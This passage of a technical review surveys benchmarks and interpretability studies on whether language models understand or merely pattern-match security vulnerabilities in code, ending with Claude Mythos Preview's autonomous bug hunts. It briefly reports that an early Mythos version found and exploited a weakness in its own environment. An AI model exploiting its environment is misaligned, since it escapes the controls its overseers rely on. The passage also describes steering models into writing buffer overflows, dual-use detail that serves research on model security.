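That program belongs to SecLLMHolmes, a benchmark released in December 2023 and published in 2024. It has 228 scenarios: 48 hand-written programs, 30 taken from real bugs, and 150 edited programs. Ullah and colleagues tested eight models, and GPT-4 was the strongest. When names were changed or library functions added, GPT-4 gave wrong answers in 17% of cases and PaLM 2 in 26%.

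The prompt made a large difference. In 84 of the edited programs, the changes were neutral, such as a renamed function, unreachable code or extra white space. On these programs, 12 of GPT-4's answers went from right to wrong when the prompt told it to work through the code like a security expert but gave no examples, and none did when the prompt included worked examples. The other 66 edits were less neutral, and familiar-looking code in them could sway GPT-4's verdict. Even with the examples, its answer went from right to wrong on 10 of them.

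Some of these changes in verdict may have been random rather than caused by the edits, because GPT-4 didn't always give the same answer to the same code, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. With one prompt, it recognised the ampersand flaw in only 4 of 10 identical runs.

Steady answers don't prove much either, because a model that always gives the same answer passes any test of neutral edits. With the plainest prompt, the open model CodeLlama 34B never went from right to wrong under the 84 neutral edits. But it had judged only 7 of the 12 original programs correctly, and in repeated runs on two vulnerable programs and their repaired versions, it flagged all four as vulnerable every time.

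Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) therefore asked more specific questions in *SV-TrustEval-C*. They generated about 2,600 program variants and 9,401 multiple-choice questions from 377 files in the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of small C programs with planted flaws. Some questions concern structure, such as whether changing a certain variable would affect a certain function call. Others concern meaning, either whether an altered program is still vulnerable or which condition would repair it without breaking its functionality.

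Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, answered 69% of the structural questions correctly but only 26% of the semantic ones. GPT-4-turbo scored 63% and 31%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on pattern matching than on logical reasoning.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The models had to reply with a letter and could write at most 50 tokens, so they had no room to reason in writing. The team also left out o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), because of the cost and time. GPT-4-turbo chose the right repair in 31% of questions without examples but in only 1.5% with them. Random guessing would score higher than 1.5%, so the model was probably misreading the question in some consistent way. The results do show that these models could often trace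 how the parts of a small program affect each other and still couldn't say, without first reasoning in writing, what that meant for security.

### What goes wrong in the explanations

Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is Machine*, gave 14 models a paired test on 386 real functions. On average, the models gave both versions the same verdict in 70% of pairs. GPT-4-turbo gave different verdicts in about a third of pairs, judging both versions correctly in 19% of all pairs and both incorrectly in 14%.

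To find out why, three of the researchers read 300 answers that had called a function vulnerable and found no error in 44% of them. The most common mistakes concerned checks, which are lines that test whether a value fits its buffer or a pointer is valid. Of the 159 answers that discussed such a check, 80 got it wrong, often by overlooking it. Misread arithmetic (8 of 96 answers) and misread pointer operations (9 of 147) were much rarer.

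So the models usually read single operations correctly but lost track of the line that made the code safe. Pattern matching would produce this kind of error. But the sample somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it contains only answers that reported a vulnerability, and overlooking a check is a typical cause of false alarms.

Explanations are also hard to audit. In one published example, a patched function (CVE-2018-16435) limits two numbers to 32,766, adds one to each, multiplies them together and multiplies the result by the size of a pointer. GPT-4 noticed the limit but warned that the product could still be too large for a 32-bit number, and the auditors marked this as an arithmetic error. They would be right if pointers took four bytes, but they used eight, as most current computers do, and their total is missing its leading digit. The product can reach 8.6 billion, twice what 32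 bits can hold. Whether GPT-4's warning was a false alarm depends on how the allocation routine stores the size, which the function doesn't show.

In the largest audit so far, *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten newer models about 114 real bugs and their patched versions. The models included xAI's Grok-4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used a basic prompt, asking whether the code was vulnerable, and a guided prompt, asking whether it had a named type of weakness. GPT-5 then compared each stated cause with a reference that human experts had verified. On 400 outputs that people also graded, GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of the cases where it found a mismatch and 1.5% where it found a match.

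Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 30.3% came with a wrong reason. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% with the guided one. In one example, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function that reads past the end of a buffer in a call to `strncpy`. But its explanation placed the flaw on a different line, in a call to `sprintf`, and described the faulty `strncpy` call as good practice. A developer who followed this explanation would have repaired the wrong line. Tutorials often recommend `strncpy` as the safer copying routine, so the mistake looks like pattern matching.

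The 30% figure largely reflects poor detection. Only 51% of all verdicts were correct with the basic prompt and 54% with the guided one, about what random guessing would achieve. When accuracy is that close to chance, many of the correct verdicts must be lucky guesses, and a lucky guess will usually come with a wrong reason.

The researchers sorted the mistakes into 12 kinds, in four groups:

| Group | Kinds of error |
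|---|---|
| Focus | Examining the wrong part of the code |
| Code structure and meaning | Misreading how data moves, which branches run, what happens inside one function, or how functions interact |
| Logic | Ignoring evidence against the conclusion, mistaking a superficial feature for the cause, assuming something false about the program's surroundings, or self-contradiction |
| Text generation | Inventing code that isn't there, constructing far-fetched attacks, or padding with generalities |

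GPT-5 labeled 2,846 faulty explanations with these categories. Errors about code structure and errors of logic were the most common in every model. One of the most frequent errors was ignoring contrary evidence, such as an existing check, which matches what Steenhoek and colleagues found in older models. The models invented code less often.

Errors also tended to come in chains, where a model misread a branch and then based its next step on that mistake. So many of the failures seem to be flawed attempts to work out what the program does, rather than pure pattern matching, though mistaking a superficial feature for the cause is pattern matching by definition.

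### Edited code and graded explanations together

Lu and colleagues also combined the two kinds of test. They took 100 Juliet programs, removed comments and names that gave away the answer, and applied 26 transformations such as renaming variables and inserting dead code. They left the lines that caused each flaw unchanged and checked that every program still compiled and behaved as before.

Their measure, a reasoning F1, counts a flaw as found only if the model also names its cause. Harmless edits to the code lowered the ten-model average by 26.7 percentage points with the basic prompt, from about 53% to 27%, and by 14.5 points with the guided prompt, from 62% to 48%. Small programs with planted flaws should be easy, so losing half the score with the basic prompt is a serious failure.

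An F1 score hides what kind of failure it was. The published precision and recall allow a reconstruction of the counts for the four best-known models, with about 50 vulnerable and 50 safe programs in each set:

| Model | Prompt | Flaws correctly explained, before and after edits | False alarms, before and after edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Basic | 22, then 14 | 38, then 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Guided | 26, then 41 | 25, then 49 |
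| DeepSeek-R1 | Basic | 36, then 24 | 10, then 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Guided | 39, then 32 | 2, then 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Basic | 38, then 12 | 22, then 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Guided | 48, then 38 | 2, then 5 |
| Grok-4 | Basic | 37, then 13 | 20, then 45 |
| Grok-4 | Guided | 45, then 37 | 2, then 13 |

With the basic prompt, Gemini and Grok flagged nearly all the safe programs after the edits and correctly explained only about a quarter of the real flaws. Perhaps they reported the dead code and odd names instead. When the prompt named the type of weakness, both models explained over 70% of the flaws despite the edits, and Gemini raised only five false alarms. A model that relied on surface patterns probably couldn't do that. The edits seem to have hurt the models' choice of what to examine more than their analysis of it.

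Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception: with the guided prompt, its F1 rose after the edits. Lu and colleagues suggest that its training had prepared it for such transformations. Judging by the counts, though, its F1 seems to have risen because it flagged almost everything, so it caught more flaws but also nearly doubled its false alarms.

The recall figures imply 50 vulnerable programs before the edits and 52 after. Edits that preserve behaviour can't change that number, so the two sets of programs don't match perfectly. But a difference of two programs is too small to explain drops of this size.

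### How much of the failure was missing information

Like the detector benchmarks, many tests of prompted models are flawed because they show only an isolated function. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* describes a function that kept the length of a message in a variable too small for anything over 64 kilobytes, so a longer message received too little memory (CVE-2017-7875). The fix was a larger variable. Given only the fixed function, GPT-4o flagged the risk of `erealloc`, the routine that enlarges the buffer, failing and returning an invalid pointer. The warning was reasonable given the routine's name, but in this program `erealloc` quits when it fails, which the function alone does not show.

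The same study tested 13 models on 400 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. With isolated functions, most models were right 50% to 55% of the time. The researchers then added the functions each function calls, along with type definitions and global variables, and counted a detection only if the model named the right cause. DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy. It judged both versions correctly in 37% of pairs, and in about 10% it found the bug but wrongly flagged the patched version too. So when it found a bug, it recognised the repair about four times in five.

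Larger models clearly did better than smaller ones in this setting, but not on isolated functions, where a model with 8 billion parameters matched one with 671 billion. Testing models on isolated functions therefore probably doesn't measure their ability.

However, besides changing the context, the researchers marked the lines and parameters connected with the flaw and told the model to consider only those. If the model flagged patched code for an unrelated reason, they told it to disregard that reason and look again, for up to four rounds. The improvement to 67% reflects all of these changes together.

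The audit by Lu and colleagues helps separate them. Their prompts also contained surrounding code, including callers, but didn't mark any lines. Reasoning F1 for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 ranged from about 29% to 50%, compared with 60% for DeepSeek-R1 when it had marked lines and second chances. The comparison is rough because the bugs were different, but it suggests that marking the lines contributed a good part of the gain.

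Models also failed when the code was short and complete. On textbook examples averaging 25 lines, the models that Steenhoek and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of 42% to 67%, where guessing gives 50%. The team also used static analysis to annotate where a pointer could be null, where the function checked it and where the function used it. For three models, the annotations cut errors about the checks by 15% to 70%, but the models still didn't combine the facts, and their verdicts hardly improved.

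*Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad, 2025) offers weaker evidence. It introduced VulnSage, a set of 593 vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel, Mozilla's software and the virtualisation system Xen, and graded only the models' verdicts. The models received all the functions that the fix had changed, which are not necessarily the callers. CodeLlama 34B detected 63% of vulnerabilities confined to one function and 72% of those spread over several files. But the two groups contained different bugs, and the single-function group had only 27. The best prompt averaged 58% accuracy across ten models on both vulnerable and patched code.

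VulnSage also checks for memorisation by testing the models on bugs disclosed after their training cutoffs. Accuracy on these bugs was higher for vulnerable code (67.5%) and lower for patched code (51%), so overall accuracy barely changed. Zibaeirad takes this as evidence of reasoning. The result gives no evidence of memorisation, but the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 20 bugs.

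A cleaner experiment would vary the surrounding code and hold everything else fixed. *LLM4Vuln* (2024) proposed a similar framework, which separates a model's reasoning from the knowledge, context and prompt it receives. Without such a result for these models, any exact figure for the share of errors caused by missing code would be a guess. Missing code probably explains many of the false alarms on patched functions. It explains much less of the failure to find flaws, because DeepSeek-R1 still missed about half of the vulnerable functions when it had the context and the marked lines.

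Agents can fetch the context they need. In an exploratory run with the basic prompt, Lu and colleagues measured a reasoning F1 of 78% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 81% for OpenAI's Codex, both much higher than any score the ten models achieved on real bugs. But agents also choose what to read and can return to a question several times, so context alone doesn't explain the improvement.

### How old the tested models are

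Ullah and colleagues tested models from 2023, more than three years older than the strongest models of late 2026. The best models in the audit by Steenhoek and colleagues date from late 2023, and the newest in *SV-TrustEval-C* is Llama 3.1, from July 2024. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the strongest models in the context study, came out in January 2025. VulnSage used only open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, which were well behind the leading models even at the time. The newest of the ten models in *Beyond True or False* dates from July 2025, and the study's later experiments add Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

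Those later experiments came close to repeating the paired test by Steenhoek and colleagues, on which GPT-4-turbo had scored 53%. They reused 114 code samples from SVEN, the dataset behind that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69% with a simple prompt, and it also had to give the right cause. However, the experiments used only part of the original set and scored answers on patched code more leniently. SVEN had also been public for two years, so a newer model might have trained on it. The results still clearly point to improvement, although the indiscriminate flagging of C code in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* suggests that one old weakness persisted.

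These results therefore can't show how the models of late 2026 reason, but they do suggest which abilities were hard to acquire. Models learned to describe code fluently well before they could reliably notice that a patch had worked.

### Whether the explanation is the reasoning

Grading explanations is useful for finding the causes of mistakes only if the explanation has something to do with how the model reached its verdict. The word "faithful" can mean two things here. Ullah and colleagues call reasoning faithful when the right answer comes with the right reason. By that standard GPT-4 did well on their short programs: of 626 correct answers with a stated reason, only 14 had a wrong one. (Their prompts named the weakness, and their grading relied partly on how similar the wording was to a reference.)

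In the stricter sense, an explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the verdict. Comparing it with a reference can't establish that, because a model could recognise a familiar flaw by pattern matching and then write out the correct textbook steps for it.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning contradicts its verdict. In one SecLLMHolmes answer, chat-bison observed that a program blocked semicolons but not other dangerous characters, said that command injection was possible, and then declared the code safe. Each of the five main models gave between 16 and 31 answers with correct reasoning and a wrong verdict. In the context study, the researchers examined 21 patched functions that DeepSeek-R1 had wrongly flagged and a sister model had cleared. In six of them, DeepSeek-R1 had reached the right analysis and then abandoned it.

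In other cases, the written reasoning does seem to contribute to the answer. GPT-3.5 found no null-pointer flaw in a short program when asked directly. When prompted to list the risky operations and examine each one, it identified that the program never checks whether a file has opened, and changed its answer. A model produces text in order, so steps written before the verdict can influence it, while an explanation written afterwards can't and may be only a plausible justification.

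Lu and colleagues tried to link the two more closely by training models to write their reasoning as a graph, in which every step cites the earlier steps it depends on. The training rewarded complete chains and correct conclusions. Reasoning F1 for Qwen3-8B rose from 54% to 71% with the basic prompt. These explanations are easier to check, but the model could still reach a verdict first and then add citations to support it.

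A more direct check treats the explanation as a prediction. If a model says that `encode` is vulnerable because an ampersand takes five bytes, then enlarging the buffer should change its verdict, but renaming the function shouldn't. Passing many such tests would show that the verdict depends on the stated reason, whatever happens inside the model. The studies here chose their edits in advance rather than basing them on each model's explanation, so they test this only indirectly.

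## Measurements inside models as they read vulnerable code

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict, so some researchers measure what happens inside the model. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through layers that each change it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers and the model has 32 layers. The final activations determine which token the model writes next. With an open model, anyone can record the activations while the model reads a function and check whether they contain information about a flaw.

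### Probes, directions and ablations

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. Researchers run the unchanged model on functions labelled vulnerable or safe, and the probe learns how much weight to give each number in the activations to predict the label. If the probe works on new functions, the activations contain information that correlates with the label. But *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that the probe may have learned the task on its own, and that the rest of the model may be unable to use what the probe finds. Activations also carry information about the words in a function, so a probe could rely on much the same clues as a word-counting classifier.

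Researchers can treat the activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* is an arrow in that space, and the point's distance along the arrow gives a single score. Researchers can also add the arrow to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering. If the output changes as expected, the direction can influence what the model does.

An *ablation* switches off part of a model, for instance by replacing a layer's output with its average. If the model's verdict on the code changes, that part contributed to the verdict. But the contribution may be very general, since removing a layer that the model needs to read C at all would also stop it from finding bugs. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the question of whether a model encodes a property from the question of which component causes a behaviour.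 Finding out which algorithm connects the input to the behaviour is harder still.

### Ranking code and classifying it

In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters as they read C functions. The main dataset has 1,618 pairs, each a vulnerable function and its patched version. They trained some probes on only the vulnerable functions to tell types of weakness apart, and others to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones.

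They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the second task, this is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen patched one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike precision, AUROC doesn't depend on how common bugs are or on the threshold for a warning.

A linear probe could tell two types of weakness apart with a median AUROC of 0.877, but its AUROC for telling vulnerable code from patched code was at most 0.648. Replacing the probe with a small neural network didn't help.

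A probe could produce the first result without any information about the flaw, because code that builds database queries looks different from code that manages memory, whether or not either has a bug. Closely related memory errors, which occur in similar code, were much harder to separate (0.58 to 0.72). Melo and colleagues themselves treat this task as a measure of what the code does, not of whether it is safe.

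They then looked for a direction that pointed from patched code towards vulnerable code. At each layer, they averaged the activations of the vulnerable functions in the training data (v̄) and of the patched functions (s̄), and scaled the difference to length 1:

d = (v̄ − s̄) / ‖v̄ − s̄‖

For a new pair with activations v and s, the direction ranks the pair correctly if (v − s) · d > 0, meaning the vulnerable version lies further along d. At most layers, it ranked 87–88% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Averages for different groups of the eight models ranged from 83% to 86%, and two other datasets of C code gave similar results.

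An invented example shows how one direction can rank pairs well and still classify badly. Suppose four functions have these positions along d:

| Function | Vulnerable version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| C | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| D | 7.2 | 7.0 |

The vulnerable version has the higher value in every pair, so the ranking within pairs is perfect. But the patched version of D has a higher value than the vulnerable versions of A, B and C, and no threshold classifies more than five of the eight versions correctly. The vulnerable version has the higher value in 10 of the 16 possible pairings of a vulnerable version with a patched one, so the AUROC is 0.625.

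A patch moves a model's activations a short distance in a fairly consistent direction, while the activations for different functions are much further apart. This description is simpler than that of Melo and colleagues, who say that the models encode vulnerability as a comparison between two pieces of code. Each model read one function at a time and had nothing to compare it with.

Melo and colleagues suggest that this helps explain how models can discover zero-days even though classifiers fail. That seems doubtful, because someone hunting for an unknown bug doesn't have the patched version. They acknowledge that 87% is not a detection score, and propose using the direction in code review, where both the old and new versions of the code are available. They also recommend it for deciding which code to inspect first. But that requires ranking different functions against each other, and the models'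 AUROC, which measures this ability, was only modestly better than chance.

### Vulnerability, or what patches have in common

Many security patches, like the one-line fix to `greet`, add a check and an early `return`. A direction that tracked these additions would rank most pairs correctly without representing vulnerability.

Melo and colleagues tested whether code length could explain their results. The vulnerable versions in their main dataset were 20% longer on average, which is surprising if patches mostly add lines. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that length could predict, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.66. They say the direction also holds up after this correction, but they give corrected figures only for classifying functions, and the 87% result is for ranking pairs.

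They also computed separate directions for memory errors, injection, resource leaks and information disclosure. A direction from one family correctly ranked pairs from another 84% of the time on average, but only 70–75% of the time when injection was involved. Either a shared concept of vulnerability or a shared style of patching would produce this result.

The direction was already present at layer 3 and stayed nearly the same until layer 23. A model should need several layers to work out which values a function can reach, so a direction that appears this early is more likely to reflect the words and symbols in the code than those values.

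To separate the possibilities, researchers would need pairs whose edits were unrelated to security, such as tidying the code. If the direction ranked those pairs consistently too, it would be tracking edits in general. Melo and colleagues concede that it may partly do so, but they leave the test to future work because suitable data is scarce, and the C++ collection they mention has 16 examples.

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this control, but uses different data. The researchers showed models a secure and an insecure version of the same short program, labelled A and B, and compared the activations that followed each choice to extract a direction. They extracted a second direction from programs where they had planted ordinary bugs. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical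 to 0 for unrelated.

In two general Llama models, the similarity between the security direction and the correctness direction was 0.02 and 0.09, so the security direction wasn't just a direction for corrected code. In three models specialised for code, the similarity was higher (0.19 to 0.44). Security directions from Python and C++ were much closer to each other (0.85 to 0.95), so they can't depend on the syntax of one language. But the programs were synthetic, and a planted bug may look quite different from a missing security check.

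Steering also gave some evidence that this direction affects the model's output. Adding it in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B made the model choose the secure version more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In one example, the model finished a program that saved an order in a database. It kept the user's input separate from the database command when the direction was added, but pasted the input straight into the command when the direction was subtracted. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) applies a similar method with a separate probe for each type of vulnerability.

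So the model's choice between safe and unsafe code depends on something this direction captures. But that may be familiar rules, such as never pasting user input into a database command, and a model can follow such a rule without tracing where the input comes from.

### Signals that the model's answer misses

The models in the previous section often gave a vulnerable function and its patch the same verdict, but their activations may still have differed. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) investigated this by training probes for five open models on Python functions with four types of weakness, including SQL injection. Wiryadi then tested the probes on real vulnerabilities of other types.

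For 147 of these vulnerabilities, the fix changed a single function. The probes ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one in 61% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. The models' written yes-or-no answers were the same for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases, and right for both in at most 13%.

This comparison favours the probe because the probe ranks the two versions, while the model classifies each one. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 80% for one version and 75% for the other will normally write "yes" for both. Wiryadi therefore also ranked the versions by the probability that the model assigned to "yes". When the models reasoned in writing first, this method ranked 45% to 58% of pairs correctly. The probe scored higher for all five models, but the difference was statistically significant for only one.

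The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled vulnerable functions, while the prompts contained a few examples at most. The activations seem to contain a little more information than the answers, but that doesn't mean the model had identified the code as vulnerable and then left this out of its answer.

Wiryadi's 61–67% is also far below the 87–88% that Melo and colleagues found. His test was harder because he kept whole projects and types of weakness out of the training data. Their main precaution was to keep both versions of a function together when they split the data. In preliminary runs on weaknesses that mostly occur in C and C++, his probes did no better than chance. He leaves open whether the language, the types of weakness or the small sample was responsible.

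### Whether a small model looks for signs of safety

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) tried to identify which parts of a model produce the verdict. They gave Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with only 2 billion parameters, 472 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable. They focused on attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses information from.

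The researchers compared each attention head's behaviour on vulnerable and safe functions that the model had classified correctly. In the five heads they ranked highest, attention was more sharply focused for safe functions than for vulnerable ones. They concluded that these heads detect signs of safety, such as bounds checks, and that the model classifies code as vulnerable when those signs are missing.

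This would be pattern matching, with safe code as the pattern, and it would miss the backwards check in XNU.

The ablations give a way to test the conclusion. They used only functions that the intact model had classified correctly, so both columns start at 100%:

| Part switched off | Vulnerable functions still classified correctly | Safe functions still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
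| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One of the five heads, in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The last row contradicts the conclusion. If the head detected signs of safety, and the model treated their absence as evidence of a flaw, switching the head off should make the model label safe code as vulnerable. Instead, the model still labelled nearly all the safe functions as safe, but no longer labelled almost four in ten vulnerable functions as vulnerable. The published table has no ablation results for the other four heads.

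The choice of functions may explain much of the pattern. The percentages fit a sample of about 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those were all the functions the model had classified correctly, it had identified only 35% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the safe ones. Its usual answer would then have been "safe", and if damage makes the model fall back on that answer, the correct verdicts it loses will mostly be "vulnerable" ones.

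Layers 7 and 11 don't fit this explanation, because removing either also changed the verdict on more than a third of the safe functions. Without layer 11, the model apparently flagged 35% of the safe functions and only 6% of the vulnerable ones. That looks more like general damage than the loss of one step in finding a flaw. The study doesn't report removing the same layers during an unrelated task, which would show how general the damage is. It also doesn't report switching off 20 random neurons to test whether the chosen 20 matter more than others.

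Differences in length could also make some attention heads seem to respond more strongly to safe code. In a longer function, a head has more tokens to attend to, so its attention will tend to look less focused. The researchers balanced the number of vulnerable and safe functions, but they don't report matching their lengths. They also found far more active units for vulnerable functions, which might be because those functions were longer.

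A better test would add an irrelevant bounds check to a vulnerable function. If the model bases its verdict on signs of safety, the verdict should change to "safe". Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that such checks could make the model miss the vulnerability, but they didn't test this.

Their evidence for where the verdict forms is stronger. Adding the average activations of safe functions to those of vulnerable functions changed more than 45% of the verdicts to "safe" at layer 14 of 26, but less than 20% in the first ten layers. The middle layers therefore carry information that affects the verdict, although the experiment doesn't show what it is.

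### Abstract features in a larger model

The clearest evidence of an abstract concept comes from an older but larger model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) examined Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from millions. They call these directions features and interpret each one by looking at what activates it.

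One feature activates on security vulnerabilities in code. It also activates on images of people bypassing security measures, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. These images contain no function names or C syntax, so the feature seems to represent something more general than how insecure code looks.

The feature could also change what the model wrote. Normally, Claude reserved enough memory for a piece of text and the zero byte that ends it. When the researchers raised the feature to five times its highest observed value, Claude didn't reserve the extra byte, so the code it wrote had a buffer overflow. This is the same off-by-one error that a 16-character name triggers in `greet`.

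A model can have a feature for insecure code without being able to tell whether a particular function is insecure. The feature might respond to any code that resembles textbook vulnerabilities, and the published examples don't test whether it stops activating when a patch removes the flaw. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns more generally that researchers name features after the examples that activate them most strongly, even though most of a feature's activity may occur on unrelated text.

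Another feature, more directly related to program understanding, activates on errors in code. It responds to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Suppressing this feature made Claude predict the output the program would have produced without the error.

The other feature activates on functions that perform addition. In one test, a function named `bar` only called another function. The feature activated on `bar` when the called function added its inputs, but not when it multiplied them. Claude must have carried information from the called function to its caller, as a person looking for bugs also has to do, though usually across much more code. Raising the feature's activation made Claude report the product of 1 and 2 as 3, so the feature affected the calculation.

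Probes have found similar abilities in much simpler settings. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jin and Rinard trained a model on small programs that operate in a grid. Linear probes recovered a program's current and future states from the model's activations. But the paper also cites a 2022 study in which Troshin and Chirkova found that the code models of the time represented syntax and names well but captured little about whether two programs compute the same thing.

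### From single functions to real hunts

These measurements are evidence against the simplest form of pattern matching, because a security direction that works in both Python and C++ can't depend on a particular word such as `strcpy`. They don't rule out matching on more abstract patterns, such as a missing check. The best internal evidence for program understanding, the addition feature, comes from toy programs without vulnerabilities, and nobody in these studies connected such a feature to finding a bug.

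None of the vulnerability experiments studied hypothesis-and-test search. The models read a fixed piece of code and couldn't run it, fetch its callers or return to an earlier guess. Most of the models were also far smaller than those used in the recent discoveries.

None of these studies examined a frontier agent during a real search for vulnerabilities. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's analyses of its model Claude Mythos Preview, comes closest. It reports that a feature for software vulnerabilities was active while an early version of the model found and exploited a weakness in its environment.

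Anthropic now has *natural language autoencoders*, which translate a model's activations into text, so it may be feasible to study a real vulnerability hunt. The study could record when information about the flaw first appears in the activations. If they identify the cause before the agent runs anything, reading the code was enough to find the bug, and the test only confirmed it. If that information appears only after a crash, the agent relied more on the test to find the bug.

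## Tests on isolated functions, and how they differ from searching a codebase

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to release widely at first. The announcement featured a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a similar system known for its security. Within two days, the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis when given the right function. Other groups then gave models the same bugs with more of the surrounding code, so we can compare how well models recognise a flaw with how well they find it.

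### Two very different tasks

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that gave Anthropic's model a project's source code and a running copy of the program in an isolated container. The model first ranked the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the most promising, with a prompt that essentially asked them to find a security vulnerability. The agents could run the program to test their guesses, and a final agent reviewed their reports. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, costing under $20,000 in total, produced the 27-year-old bug and several dozen other findings.

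In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort, 2026), AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, set a much narrower task. He cut out the vulnerable FreeBSD function and showed it to eight models, and each answered one question without any tools. The prompt explained that the function handles credentials from the network and that the sender controls their length. Fort also gave hints, such as a suggestion to consider "wraparound", which happens when a number passes its largest possible value and starts again from the bottom.

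All eight models spotted the FreeBSD overflow, in which the function copies a credential into a 128-byte buffer without checking that it fits. One was GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI that uses only 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time. The models also calculated how much of the buffer was left when the copy began, so they did more than name a familiar type of bug. Seven answered 96 bytes. DeepSeek R1 answered 88, which Fort calls arguably the most precise figure, but 96 is correct because the function first writes eight fields of four bytes each.

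The OpenBSD bug was much harder, because the crash happens only when a missing check, a comparison that wraps around and a null pointer combine. Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain, and it also proposed essentially the fix that OpenBSD adopted. The Chinese open model Kimi K2 recovered part of the chain. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the FreeBSD bug correctly, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios". Each grade is based on a single answer, so the ranking might change if the test were repeated.

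Fort says that these results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier wrote that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models, but his sentence didn't mention that the models were given isolated functions.

### A Java function that only looks vulnerable

Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short piece of Java from a public benchmark by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The important lines are these:

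```java
valuesList.add("safe");
valuesList.add(param);        // the user's input
valuesList.add("moresafe");
valuesList.remove(0);
bar = valuesList.get(1);
sql = "SELECT * from USERS where USERNAME='foo' and PASSWORD='" + bar + "'";
```

It looks like a textbook SQL injection, where a program pastes a user's input into a database command, letting the user rewrite the command. To know whether it is one, we have to work out what `bar` contains.

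Java numbers list items from 0. After the first three lines, "safe" is at position 0, the user's input is at position 1 and "moresafe" is at position 2. The fourth line removes the item at position 0, and the other two move down by one. Position 1 now holds "moresafe", so `bar` gets that value and the user's input never reaches the database.

If the fourth line were missing, `bar` would contain the user's input and the code would be vulnerable. The two versions look almost the same, so a pattern matcher should report SQL injection in both.

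Most of the models gave the wrong answer. Of 13 Anthropic models, only Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly right, and four more gave partly right or borderline answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were wrong in all three of their runs. Its o3 model was right in all three, and added that the code was safe only by accident and that one edit could make it vulnerable.

Model size seems to predict the results poorly in either direction. Fort describes them as close to inverse scaling, with small models beating large ones, and GPT-OSS-20b was right where the larger GPT-OSS-120b was wrong. But o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which were among the leading reasoning models of 2025, were right in every run.

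The wrong answers also had different causes. Claude 3 Haiku called the code a "classic SQL injection", which looks like pure pattern matching. Claude Sonnet 4.5 traced the list but put the user's input at position 1, as if the other items had not moved. Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned "moresafe" and GPT-OSS-120b reasoned through the list, yet both still reported a serious vulnerability. In those two cases, the code's resemblance to a SQL injection may have influenced the answer more than the trace did.

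This is one example, and Fort thinks it is almost certainly in the training data of large models, so some of the right answers could be memorised. He first ran the test in May 2025. The code is bad practice and a reviewer could reasonably ask for a change, but it is wrong to claim that the user's input reaches the database.

### The same function after the repair

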